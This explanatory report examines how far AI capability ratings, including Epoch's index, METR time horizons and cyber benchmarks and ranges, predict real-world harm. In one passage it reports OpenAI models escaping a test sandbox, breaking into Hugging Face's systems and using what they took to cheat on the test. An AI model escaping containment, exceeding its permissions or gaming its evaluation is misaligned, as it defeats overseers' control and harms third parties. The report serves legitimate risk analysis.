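# How far numeric capability ratings of AI systems predict their potential for harm

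## What a capability rating measures and what harm depends on

A capability rating is a numeric measure of how well an AI system performs a defined set of tasks. One example is the share of hacking exercises that the system solves. Another is its time horizon, the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, usually 50% or 80%, where length is the time a skilled person would need. AI developers publish such ratings when they release a system, and government institutes and independent testers produce their own. Many people treat the ratings as a sign of danger, since a system that solves more hacking exercises could presumably help a criminal more. How much it helps criminals in practice depends on factors that the exercises don't measure, such as who can use the system and how well the targets defend themselves.

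Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey to which over 100 experts contributed, that test results alone do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be once people use it. They call this an "evaluation gap". Ratings may still help with prediction, but how much they help depends heavily on what is being predicted.

### Ratings, models and systems

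A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which testers use to compare systems. In cybersecurity, the tasks are often capture-the-flag exercises, where the system must break into a practice computer and find a hidden piece of text. A system that finds the text in 40 of 50 exercises gets a rating of 80%. Some organisations combine a system's results on many benchmarks into a single rating, called a composite index.

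A capability rating describes one configuration of an AI system, though people often quote it as if it belonged to the model alone. The model is the trained network, and the system is the model with its tools, software, permissions and safeguards. Part of that software is the scaffold, which lets the model use tools, keep notes, retry and work in many steps. A model with only a chat window can propose a command for somebody to type, but a model with a scaffold and a terminal can run the command, read the error message and try something else. The European Commission, in its guidance on the AI Act, the European Union's law on AI, similarly counts AI agents as systems because they typically contain a model but usually have an interface as well. A rating also depends on elicitation, the effort that testers make to bring out a model's best performance.

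Safeguards are the refusals, filters, monitoring and access limits that restrict what users can get from a model. Testers who want to know the most a model can do may ask for a version with few safeguards, and the score then describes a version that ordinary customers never use.

A capability rating also leaves out propensity, which is how often a system does a harmful thing when it is able to. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) separates capability from propensity, and the two require different experiments. Testers measure capability by pressing a model to help with a computer intrusion, for example, and propensity by putting it in many situations and counting how often it deceives or flatters.

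Article 3 of the AI Act, as published by the European Commission, defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. An 80% score on a hacking benchmark can be read as the probability that a system solves an exercise, which is different from the probability that it causes harm.

### From a score to a harm

Several conditions must hold before the capability measured by the 80% score can leave a hospital unable to open its patient files. The system in use must be about as able as the tested system. Someone must have access to it, and either that person must misuse it or the system must act without permission. The target's defences must also fail. The severity of the harm then depends on what those defences protected.

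A score can overstate or understate what the deployed system can do. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of possible routes to catastrophe, points out that a strong result on a reasoning task does not establish reliable planning or tool use. On the other hand, several moderate abilities may be enough to cause harm if a workflow combines them well, and a narrow skill can matter a lot when it operates through a powerful interface. A criminal group might also build a better scaffold than the testers did. Lukošiūtė and Swanda point out in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (2025) that the scaffold in a benchmark is only one of those that could be built.

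According to Recital 110 of the AI Act, large-scale risks increase with a model's capabilities and reach, and also depend on its autonomy, its tools, how its developer releases it and the chance that somebody removes its guardrails. The guardrails matter most for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Someone who downloads a model can run it where the developer can't monitor its use, and may be able to train away its refusals.

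An AI model can cause the same damage by helping a malicious user or by acting without permission. Carter Musheno distinguishes these two routes in *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 guide from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. A model that acts without permission may be too weak to hurt anybody, but some models are capable enough to do damage this way. On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cybersecurity test had escaped their isolated environment, reached the internet and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, where they obtained information that helped them cheat on the test. OpenAI was running these models itself, so vetting customers would not have prevented the break-in.

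Harm also depends heavily on what the would-be attacker already has. The CSIS guide describes a ladder of expertise, money, materials and access leading up to a gate, the point at which a particular harm becomes feasible for a particular actor. AI adds rungs to the ladder, so it may explain uranium enrichment to a novice, but the novice would still lack centrifuges. A state with a civilian nuclear industry may lack only the rungs that AI can supply. Researchers use the word uplift for the change in what people achieve with an AI system compared with a stated alternative, such as internet search alone. On the guide's account, uplift differs between actors even when the AI system's score is the same. The gate's height represents only how difficult an attack is, and a difficult attack may do less damage than an easy one.

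Defences also change, partly because defenders use the same skills. After the July break-in, Hugging Face reported that AI had let it reconstruct more than 17,000 logged events in hours instead of days. A general rise in AI hacking ability therefore helps both attackers and defenders, and hacking scores don't measure which side gains more.

### The three parts of a risk assessment

Risk assessors usually divide their work into three parts, and Lukošiūtė and Swanda of Cisco Systems apply the same division to AI and hacking. Hazard identification means describing a specific way harm could occur, such as an attacker using a model to find flaws in code. Frequency analysis estimates how often that will happen, and consequence analysis estimates how much harm follows when it does.

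Choosing a benchmark identifies a hazard, at least implicitly. The score then helps estimate how often attacks will succeed, because it bears on whether an attempt would work, but it provides very little of the other information needed to assess risk. Whether attackers make an attempt also depends on whether the tool cuts their costs, lets them target many victims at once, demands much expertise, or helps them evade existing defences. The consequences depend on who the attackers are and what they want, whether AI makes a new kind of attack possible, and how many people can now attack who could not before.

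Phishing shows that AI systems can be good at a harmful task without the harm becoming more frequent. Language models write fluent scam e-mails cheaply and in bulk, but the FBI's complaint centre saw no notable increase in reported phishing from 2022 to 2023, even though OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022. A separate count by the Anti-Phishing Working Group dropped suddenly in 2023, which the group attributed to the closure of Freenom, a provider of free web domains. Lukošiūtė and Swanda infer that writing the e-mail is probably not what limits phishing. They allow that criminals may have been slow to adopt the tools, and the figures are too early to rule this out.

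They also bring in an argument by Cormac Herley, that scammers make their e-mails implausible on purpose so that only the most gullible people reply. If he is right, a test of fluent writing has poor validity as a measure of phishing danger. (Validity is the degree to which evidence supports the meaning or use that people give to a score.)

Testing also has a limited place in the European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which developers can sign to help demonstrate that they comply with the AI Act. Evaluating the model is only one of five activities that signatories use to analyse each large-scale risk. They also gather information that isn't specific to one model, such as past incidents, work out the pathways to harm, estimate probability and severity, and monitor the model after release. Signatories nevertheless define tiers of risk in terms of capabilities.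 Such a tier acts as a capability threshold, a stated level of ability at which a developer or regulator requires stronger protections, so a rating can trigger duties before anyone has estimated the harm.

### Two systems with the same score

Suppose two systems each score 80% on the same hacking benchmark. System A runs inside a security firm, where 20 vetted employees use it on machines with no outside connection. System B has open weights, and 100,000 people have downloaded it and connected it to the internet. The numbers in the table are all invented, and they cover only deliberate misuse.

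| | System A: offline, vetted users | System B: open weights, networked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Benchmark score | 80% | 80% |
| People with access | 20 | 100,000 |
| Share who misuse it in a year | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Attempts per misuser | 5 | 5 |
| Attempts that produce a working attack | 10% | 50% |
| Working attacks that get past defences | 20% | 20% |
| Damage per successful attack | $500,000 | $500,000 |
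| Expected damage in a year | $1,000 | $25 million |

The bottom row is the product of all the rows above it except the score. For System A, that is 20 × 0.001 × 5 × 0.1 × 0.2 × $500,000.

The totals differ by a factor of 25,000. The number of users accounts for a factor of 5,000. The remaining factor of 5 comes from the share of attempts that work, which is lower for System A because a rogue employee has to carry code out of the building by hand and cannot have the system adjust it against the live target. Neither share reaches 80%, because real networks are messier than exercises. If anything, the table understates the difference, since it assumes the same rate of misuse in both groups, and vetting should lower the rate at the firm.

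If System B's score were halved to 40% and working attacks halved with it, expected damage would fall to $12.5 million, still 12,500 times the figure for System A. This comparison somewhat understates the score's importance, because the rows are not really independent. Lukošiūtė and Swanda regard strong benchmark performance as a sign that attackers are more likely to use a model, so a better score should also raise the number of attempts. But that effect would have to be very strong to make up a factor of thousands.

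How much harm System B adds to the world also depends on whether its users already had something just as good. Bengio and colleagues call this added harm marginal risk. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a provision from Google's framework that releasing a Google model is less likely to raise risk materially if another company's public model has reached the same level of capability with weaker protections against misuse.

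To cover systems that act without permission, one would replace the number of users with the number of runs of the system, and the rate of misuse with the system's propensity to act without permission. System A might then look less safe, because the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face also started out in isolation.

### Ranking, forecasting and ruling out

People who ask whether ratings predict harm may want to rank systems by danger, forecast the amount of damage, or rule out a particular harm because a system lacks a skill that the harm requires.

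A ranking requires only an order, not amounts. Capability ratings put systems in order of skill until a benchmark saturates, meaning the best systems score too high for it to separate them. The order of skill is also an order of danger if all other factors are equal or also make the more skilled system more dangerous, which is plainly not the case for Systems A and B. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* contains a ranking that holds up reasonably well. It exempts developers from its security measures against theft and leaks for any model less capable than one whose parameters are already free to download, presumably because a thief would gain little that the download does not offer. The Code requires more before a developer can treat a new model as no riskier than one it has already assessed. The new model must score no higher on the relevant benchmarks, and the developer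 must also foresee no materially different route to harm and know of no difference in propensities or safeguards that would materially raise the risk.

Forecasting damage is the most demanding of these uses because it requires a number for every row of the table. If each of the six inputs for System B is wrong by a factor of two, all in the same direction, the result is wrong by a factor of 64, and the $25 million could really be $0.4 million or $1.6 billion. Errors will seldom all run in the same direction. Still, a damage model, which tries to estimate harm from a benchmark score, has to get five of the six inputs from other sources, because the score bears directly on only one.

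Ruling out a harm takes less evidence, because the whole product is zero if any one factor is zero. If an attack requires a skill that System B lacks and its users cannot get elsewhere, the share of attacks that work is zero whether 20 people have the system or 100,000, and nobody needs to estimate the rate of misuse or the cost of a breach.

A low score is good evidence that a model cannot enable a particular harm only if three conditions hold. The skill tested must be necessary for the harm. The users must have no other source for that skill, which is a safer assumption about novices than about a state laboratory. And the testers must have tried hard enough to elicit the skill that a low score means the model lacks it. Even then, later improvements can supply the missing skill. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* requires a safety margin that accounts for both weak elicitation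 and later improvements.

The clearest case of this argument failing comes from biology. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies released models with additional safeguards after their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. That is a much weaker result than a finding that novices would succeed, but it meant the companies could no longer rely on a missing skill and had to rely on safeguards instead.

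## How many test results become one number

Systems A and B both scored 80% on a single hacking benchmark. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) note in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that most benchmarks saturate within years or even months, and then they are no longer informative. Two systems also can't be compared directly if they have no test in common. A composite index addresses both problems by placing systems that took different tests on one scale. A time horizon addresses them by replacing the percentage with a length of task. Both methods use the same S-shaped curve.

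### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, publishes a composite index called the Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI. It applies the approach of Ho and colleagues, which assumes that a model's score on a benchmark follows this formula:

score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope. The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and the slope sets how fast the score changes on either side of that point.

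If a benchmark's difficulty D and slope α were known, one score would be enough to find a model's capability C. For example, a model that scores 73% on a benchmark with a difficulty of 145 and a slope of 0.2 has odds of about 2.7 to 1. The natural logarithm of 2.7 is about 1, and dividing 1 by 0.2 gives 5, so the model's capability is 5 above the benchmark's difficulty, or 150. Because the difficulty and slope aren't known in advance, Epoch AI estimates all three quantities at once, for every model and benchmark. According to its *Methodology*, it uses only the scores, not release dates or computing power.

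Results from different tests can be combined into one number because the tests overlap in which models took them. Suppose model X took tests 1 and 2, and model Y took tests 2 and 3. Their results on test 2 indicate how far apart the models are. The fit can then compare tests 1 and 3, although no model took both.

However, the test scores don't determine the scale. Adding 10 to every capability and difficulty leaves each C − D, and so every predicted score, unchanged. Doubling all capabilities and difficulties while halving the slopes has no effect on the predicted scores either. Epoch AI therefore fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. An index of 150 doesn't mean 15% more ability than 130, because the scale's zero point is arbitrary.

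The two anchor models' scores have no margin of error, and the interval around any other model's score shows the uncertainty in its position relative to them. Epoch AI gives OpenAI's o1 a score of 142.7, with a 90% interval of 140.9 to 143.7. These values can change even if nobody retests the model, because Epoch AI refits the whole index when new results come in and may also revisit the two anchors. Anyone writing a rule that required stronger protections for models above 150 would have to specify which edition of the index applied.

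Scores near 0% or 100% contribute little to the estimate. With a slope of 0.2, one extra point of capability adds 5 percentage points to the score of a model at 50%, but less than 1 percentage point to the score of a model at 95%. Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%.

### Equal steps on the index

Suppose a new model is rated 160 and its predecessor was rated 150. On the benchmark with a difficulty of 145 and a slope of 0.2, the expected score rises from 73% to 95%. On a harder benchmark with the same slope and a difficulty of 165, it rises from 5% to 27%. The odds of success grow by a factor of about 7.4 on both benchmarks, but the expected score grows by a factor of 1.3 on the easier one and nearly 6 on the harder one.

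That difference affects the damage estimate for System B. If the easier benchmark matched what an attack requires, a ten-point rise in the index would increase the share of working attempts, and therefore the expected damage, by about a third. If the harder benchmark did, the expected damage would grow nearly sixfold. Because the index rises by ten points in both cases, a forecaster also needs to know how difficult the dangerous task is on the same scale.

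Real scores follow the same pattern. The table uses data from an older edition of Epoch AI's index, which covered 147 models and 39 benchmarks. OTIS Mock AIME consists of practice problems for an American school mathematics competition, and FrontierMath contains much harder problems, some at research level.

| Model and setting | Index | OTIS Mock AIME | FrontierMath |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 130.0 | 7% | 1% |
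| Claude Opus 4.1 (27K) | 140.6 | 69% | 7% |
| GPT-5 (medium) | 150.0 | 87% | 25% |

From the first model to the second, the index rises by about ten points, while the score on the competition problems rises by 62 percentage points and the FrontierMath score by only 6. From the second to the third, the index rises by about nine points and both scores rise by 18 percentage points. Someone who saw only the FrontierMath scores of the first two models might have concluded that little was happening.

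The slope also differs between benchmarks. Epoch AI compares WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, with ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles. Both have a difficulty of 145.4, but the slope is 0.08 for WeirdML and 0.21 for ARC-AGI. A model needs about 35 more index points to climb from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, and about 13 on ARC-AGI. The best index value has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so if success at a skill needed for an attack rises as steeply as ARC-AGI scores, the best models can go from mostly failing at it to mostly succeeding within a year.

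The index is built much like an Elo rating in chess, which uses the same kind of curve to predict a game's result from the difference between two players' ratings. A lead of 400 Elo points means odds of ten to one. Ho and colleagues compare benchmark difficulties to the Elo ratings that chess sites give to puzzles, where a player "wins" by solving the puzzle. Like Elo, the index has no maximum. Elo uses one slope for all games, whereas the index fits a separate slope to each benchmark. Predicting from a chess rating is also easier, because the rating is only used to predict more chess results.

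### Time horizons

The time horizon starts from tasks, mostly in software engineering and research, for which METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, has measured or estimated how long a skilled person needs. METR runs a model on the tasks, works out its success rate on each, and fits a logistic curve to find the length at which success falls to 50%, a procedure that Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, describes on the way to criticising it. The curve assumes that difficulty rises in step with the logarithm of human working time, so that going from one hour to two is as large a step as going from two to four. In the notation used for the index, that gives:

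chance of success on a task of length t = σ(β(log₂ H − log₂ t))

H is the 50% horizon, and β measures how quickly success declines with each doubling of task length. The logarithm of H replaces capability, and the logarithm of t replaces difficulty. Difficulty now comes from human working time, whereas the index infers it from the models' own scores.

At t = H, the bracket is zero and the chance of success is 50%. For an 80% chance, the odds must be 4 to 1, so β(log₂ H − log₂ t) must equal the natural logarithm of 4, about 1.39. The 80% horizon is therefore H divided by 2^(1.39/β). The steeper the curve, the closer the 80% horizon is to H.

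On METR's original set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at a 50% success rate but only 27 minutes at an 80% success rate, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. The first figure was the highest METR had recorded up to then, while the second was about the same as for older models. Whether Opus 4.5 counted as a big advance therefore depended on which success rate one used.

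The ratio between the two horizons is 10.7, or about 3.4 doublings, which makes β about 0.41. Each doubling of task length therefore cuts the odds of success by a third. The same curve puts the 95% horizon at about 2 minutes and the 99% horizon at about 7 seconds, which is hard to believe for a model that often finishes work lasting hours. The model probably fails some short tasks for reasons unrelated to their length. Such failures flatten the curve, lowering the 80% horizon and sometimes raising the 50% horizon.

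Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that 50% is a low bar and that nobody has data for 95% or 99%. He is right that the headline figure doesn't measure reliability, and the calculation above suggests that extending the curve won't measure it either. But the 50% figure may still be suitable for estimating harm when an attacker can retry easily and without being noticed, because such an attacker doesn't need a reliable tool. If attempts were independent and each had a 50% chance of success, at least one of three would succeed 88% of the time. When a failed attempt alerts the defenders, the 80% horizon is more relevant, though it may still overstate what the attacker could do.

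The time a task takes humans is an imperfect measure of its difficulty for an AI system. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the data for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of this time. He found that difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes and rises almost steadily elsewhere. A small improvement can therefore raise a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30, whereas the same tenfold increase from 30 minutes to 5 hours takes a large one. This is another reason to be careful with a value like 27 minutes, which is near the upper end of the range where a slight change in ability or in the fit can move the horizon a long way.

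A model's rating also depends on the choice of tasks. In January 2026 METR (2026) enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228, removed or corrected some of the old ones, and moved to different testing software. GPT-5's 50% horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214, and that of one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. METR attributes most of these changes to the new tasks and to chance variation between runs. Opus 4.5's horizon rose only from 289 minutes to 320, and its 95% interval narrowed from 110–1,268 minutes to 170–729. The estimated time for the horizon to double since 2023 also fell, from 165 days to 131.

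By October 2026, METR's data file listed Opus 4.5 at about 4.9 hours, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, so the same model has had at least three official values. Errors in the human completion times add further uncertainty, but ErnestScribbler (2026) found in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that they affect individual time horizons much more than the rate at which horizons double.

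METR has also begun to use an index, which it abbreviates as MCI. The index appears in METR's update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which presents tests of skills that could speed up AI research. The full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

### The case for a single number

Both the index and the time horizon give a model one number, which makes sense only if the model's abilities largely rise and fall together. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that a single number cannot capture everything a model can do, and say they chose one for simplicity. Their best evidence for it is how well it predicts METR's published time horizons. They used about 60% of the models with published horizons to fit a line from estimated capability to the logarithm of the horizon, then tested the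 line on the other 40%. Estimated capability accounted for 85% of the variation, compared with 75% for GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, and a median of 62% across 18 single benchmarks.

Ho and colleagues rate GPT-5's capability at 2.65 on a scale that differs from the published index's. Their line converts that rating to a time horizon of about three hours, which falls between METR's two measurements of 138 and 214 minutes. When Epoch AI launched the index, it also found that a five-point increase went with roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon.

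Still, this kind of agreement is easy to get, because newer models are better than older ones at nearly everything. Any two measures that rise over the years will correlate strongly when the sample runs from old models to new ones. Someone deciding about a release usually needs to know whether one current model is more dangerous than another of about the same age, which is harder to determine.

A single index can mispredict how models compare on a particular benchmark. In the older edition of Epoch AI's data, Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview has an index of 146.2 and GPT-5 mini, at its medium setting, has 142.0. Yet the lower-rated GPT-5 mini scored 19% on FrontierMath, while Gemini scored 10%. Ho and colleagues found that prediction errors differed by company. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which involves images, while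 Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. Ho and colleagues read this as weak evidence that the two companies train for different strengths. If a company trained its models heavily for hacking, the index could similarly underestimate their hacking ability, which matters more for safety.

Statisticians use factor analysis to look for a few unobserved quantities, called factors, that would explain why scores on different tests rise and fall together. In one analysis of 156 models, a single factor explains 75% of the variance in benchmark scores. That is a large share, but the remaining quarter still leaves a typical prediction error half as large as the spread in scores among the models, because the typical error is the square root of the unexplained variance. In another study, scores for code generation and for hard knowledge questions correlate at only 0.04, so a model's score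 on one is almost no help in predicting its score on the other.

The two findings can both be true, because correlations between test scores depend on which models and tests are included. The correlations shrink when the models are close in overall ability. Benchmarks that all require similar reasoning will yield one strong factor, and adding a few tests of a different kind can weaken it.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argues that developers should compare models by perplexity and use it to inform shared safety standards. Perplexity is a single number that measures how badly a model predicts text, rather than how well it does on tests of skill. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi points out that OpenAI's own graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. The Epoch index, by contrast, puts GPT-4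 at about 126 and GPT-5, which came before GPT-5.2, at 150. Perplexity covers only the first stage of training, and most of OpenAI's progress in those years came from later stages, so a limit based on perplexity alone would have missed that progress.

### From a general index to hacking

The general index barely measures hacking directly, because its pool of benchmarks contains almost no cybersecurity tests, as Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* acknowledges. Epoch AI looks for benchmarks that are diverse, economically valuable, unsaturated and widely used, and a hacking test may not meet any of these criteria. Any link between the general index and hacking ability must therefore come from skills that hacking shares with the tested tasks, such as programming and planning.

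Epoch AI calculates versions of the index for particular fields. The mathematics version keeps each benchmark's difficulty and slope fixed and re-estimates a model's capability from its mathematics scores alone. A model with 160 in mathematics and 155 on the general index does as well on mathematics tests as expected of a model with a general index of 160. The pool had too few cybersecurity tests for this method, so Epoch AI added 34 cyber benchmarks and refitted the difficulties and slopes as well.

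Epoch AI scales every specialised index to rise at the same overall pace as the general one, so if the general and cyber indices rise together over several years, that doesn't show that one predicts the other. Comparing them can reveal a sudden jump by one model, or a family of models that does unusually well in one field, but not whether hacking ability has been growing faster than general ability.

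Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview made one such jump in 2026. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of which test whether a model can develop exploits, which are ways of taking advantage of a known software flaw. Mythos was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval from 3 to 13 months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead. But on the general index, Mythos was not far off trend, according to Marcus, who cites a graph by the writer Ramez Naam.

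If both readings are correct, someone who relied on the general index would have seen an ordinary new model, even though the cyber tests showed a large advance. But this comparison holds only if both indices are for the same version of Mythos Preview. Anthropic had two versions, an early one whose cyber results were close to those of GPT-5.5 and a much stronger one that it gave to partner companies in April. The early version has a cyber index but no general one. Even if both indices are for the same version, a single case would show that such a gap can occur but not how often it does.

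A better test would be to compare models with nearly the same general index and see how widely their cyber scores differ. If the scores hardly differed, the general index would be a fair stand-in when cyber results are missing. A high correlation across several years of models would not be enough to show this, because newer models do better on almost any test.

A general index would fail most dangerously on a highly specialised model. Epoch AI warns that such a model may get a low general index despite being very capable in its own field. For example, a model trained mainly to write exploits might have a general index of 135 but the hacking skill of a model at 155. On a cyber benchmark with a difficulty of 145 and a slope of 0.2, an assessor who relied on the general index would expect the model to score 12%, but it would actually score 88%. A low general index is therefore poor grounds for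 ruling out a harm, even when it accurately summarises everything else the model does.

### Safety tests

Safety tests measure things like whether a model refuses dangerous requests, tells the truth or treats groups of people fairly. A single number summarises these results much less well than it summarises capability benchmarks. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* applies the family of statistical models behind the Epoch index to safety tests. One factor explains 47% of the variance across 134 AI models, and the analysis retains three factors. The typical error in predicting one test from the common factor is still about 73% of the spread among the AI models, compared with 50% in the analysis of capability benchmarks. Two AI models with the same average safety score can therefore have quite different weaknesses, and the average doesn't show which is more likely to help with an intrusion.

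Some of what safety tests have in common may also be general ability. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren and colleagues calculated a general capability score for models of that time from their results on ordinary benchmarks, then correlated it with their results on safety benchmarks. Many of the safety benchmarks correlated highly with general capability. A developer could therefore train a more capable model and present its higher safety scores as progress on safety, a practice the paper calls "safetywashing".

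The models in that study are now old, and the correlations for current ones may differ. The problem it identified matters most for tests that a model can pass by knowing more. For example, a more knowledgeable model will give fewer false answers on a truthfulness test without being any less willing to write an exploit for a criminal. In the damage calculation, greater knowledge tends to raise the share of attempts that work, and a higher truthfulness score does not offset that. When a safety score rises from one model to the next, an assessor can check for this problem by asking whether the gain is larger than the rise in general capability would predict.

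## Testing skill in cybersecurity, programming and research

The general index contains almost no cybersecurity tests, so an assessor who wants to know whether a model can break into computers needs hacking tests. Programming and research skills matter too, though they usually lead to harm less directly. Tests also vary widely within each field. A hacking test can be a small puzzle or a copy of a company's whole network, and a model can do well on the puzzle and fail on the network.

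### Hacking puzzles and real flaws

Cybench consists of 40 capture-the-flag exercises from professional competitions. Its creators ranked their difficulty by how long the fastest human team took, so the ranking doesn't depend on AI results. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues, 2026) lists 55% as the best result in a table from February 2026. Current models would almost certainly do better, since two have finished nearly all of the longest exercises in a British government test.

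Cybersecurity puzzles are designed to have a solution. BountyBench is closer to real work because it uses real software flaws for which companies paid rewards. A system has to find, exploit or repair a flaw, and testers can report the results in reward money as well as in percentages.

ExploitGym tests a narrower skill. The system receives an input that triggers a known flaw and must turn it into a working exploit. Siddik (2026) reports in *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* that Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 157 of 898 cases (17%) and GPT-5.5 in 120 (13%). The same two models nearly completed the British exercises, so hacking scores depend heavily on the test. Siddik warns that these benchmarks differ in their tasks, scaffolds and definitions of success, and that they don't estimate real-world risk.

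A 17% success rate would be poor for a professional hired to break into one particular bank. Zhuo and colleagues argue that it may be plenty for a criminal who attacks thousands of small, badly maintained systems, because failures cost so little. If an attempt costs $20 and a success brings in $5,000, the criminal breaks even at a success rate of 0.4%. The argument holds only while attempts stay cheap and failures go unpunished.

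It also assumes that attackers lack exploits. Sanabria (2026) doubts this in *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index*, because opportunistic criminals still succeed with flaws that are years old. He also sees no increase in attacks that use previously unknown flaws. If he is right, better exploit writing may for now affect the number of attacks as little as better scam e-mails apparently did.

Finding flaws is a separate skill from exploiting them. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports how well Mythos Preview found flaws in tests by XBOW, a security company. It missed 42% fewer flaws than Claude Opus 4.6, and 55% fewer when it could also read the source code. But losing access to the running program hurt its results more than losing the source code, even when the flaw lay entirely in the code. A test that supplies only code may therefore understate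 what a model can do against a live target. Mythos Preview did less well on tasks that required judgement, and XBOW rated it "Mediocre" at deciding whether commands were safe.

### Simulated networks

The British exercises come from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. It calculates time horizons for hacking much as METR does for software, mainly at an 80% success rate. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon doubled every 8 months, which means it nearly tripled in a year. In February 2026 it revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, which means a nearly sixfold increase in a year.

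Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat the faster trend, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Both succeeded almost every time on the longest tasks, despite a limit on how much text they could process. When success rates are that high, the tests can show that a model's horizon is long but can't put an upper limit on it. AISI said it did not know whether the two models' results were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

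AISI also tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model starts with a first point of access and must carry out the rest of the intrusion. One range, "The Last Ones", imitates a corporate network and requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take human experts about 20 hours. In results from May 2026, Mythos Preview finished the attack in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. The second range, "Cooling Tower", imitates an industrial control system. Its attack has only 7 steps, but no model had completed it until Mythos Preview did so in 3 of 10 attempts.

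An earlier version of Mythos Preview finished the corporate network in 3 of 10 attempts, and the later version finished it in 6 of 10. The success rate appears to have doubled, but ten attempts per version are too few to be sure. The results are compatible with a true rate between about 11% and 60% for the earlier version and between about 31% and 83% for the later one. The industrial result is stronger evidence of progress because no model had finished that range before.

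Completion rates can also rise quickly after a small improvement in skill. If a model got each of the 32 steps right 90% of the time, and one failure ended the attack, it would complete only 3% of its attempts. At 96% per step it would complete 27%, and at 98% it would complete 52%. Real steps vary in difficulty and a model can often retry, so these numbers are only a rough guide. Even so, a model can look harmless on a full-attack test shortly before a slightly better one succeeds regularly.

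The main limitation of both ranges is that nobody is defending the network. A model can try hundreds of passwords and set off every alarm without anybody disconnecting the machine it has taken over. AISI acknowledged that its evidence does not show how models would perform against defended company systems, and it is building harder ranges with active defences. For the invented System B, a range result is fairly good evidence about the share of attempts that produce a working attack, but almost no evidence about the next row of the calculation, the share of working attacks that get past defences.

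Results for newer models do not clearly show how much progress there has been since May. OpenAI classes GPT-6.2 Astra at "Critical", the highest level of cyber capability in its safety framework, but GPT-6 Astra was already at that level, so the classification doesn't show how much better its successor is. thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that AISI placed the newer model at the frontier for hacking, while the testing company Irregular found no improvement over GPT-6 Astra.

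### The Cyber Weapon Index

In September 2026, the American defence contractor Booz Allen released the Cyber Weapon Index, which rates hacking ability. The index averages two scores, each measuring a different part of an attack. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) gives results for 18 American and Chinese models.

The Vulnerability Research Score measures whether a model can find flaws in compiled software without seeing the source code. One test uses a small program in which Booz Allen planted a flaw, and the other uses a large software library with a real flaw that nobody had published.

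The Kill Chain Attainment Score measures how far a model gets through the seven stages of an intrusion into a Windows network, from scouting the network to controlling its administrator accounts. Booz Allen tests each model repeatedly, both with and without a stolen employee login. It scores the runs from the network's logs, so a model can't raise its score by falsely claiming success.

| Model | Vulnerability research | Kill chain | Index | Furthest stage reached |
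| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Mythos | 74 | 86 | 80 | Full control |
| Grok-4.5 | 43 | 55 | 49 | Full control |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 20 | 56 | 38 | Full control |
| Kimi K3 | 38 | 38 | 38 | Spread to other machines |
| GLM-5.2 | 27 | 47 | 37 | Full control |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 22 | 50 | 36 | Stolen credentials |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0 | 34 | 17 | Initial access |

Muse Spark 1.1 and Kimi K3 have the same index, although Kimi K3 is nearly twice as good at finding flaws and Muse Spark gets further inside a network. A criminal who has bought a stolen password needs the second skill much more than the first, so Muse Spark would be more useful to that criminal than its equal index suggests. Equal weights are easy to understand, but there is no reason to think that a point in vulnerability research is worth the same to an attacker as a point in intrusion.

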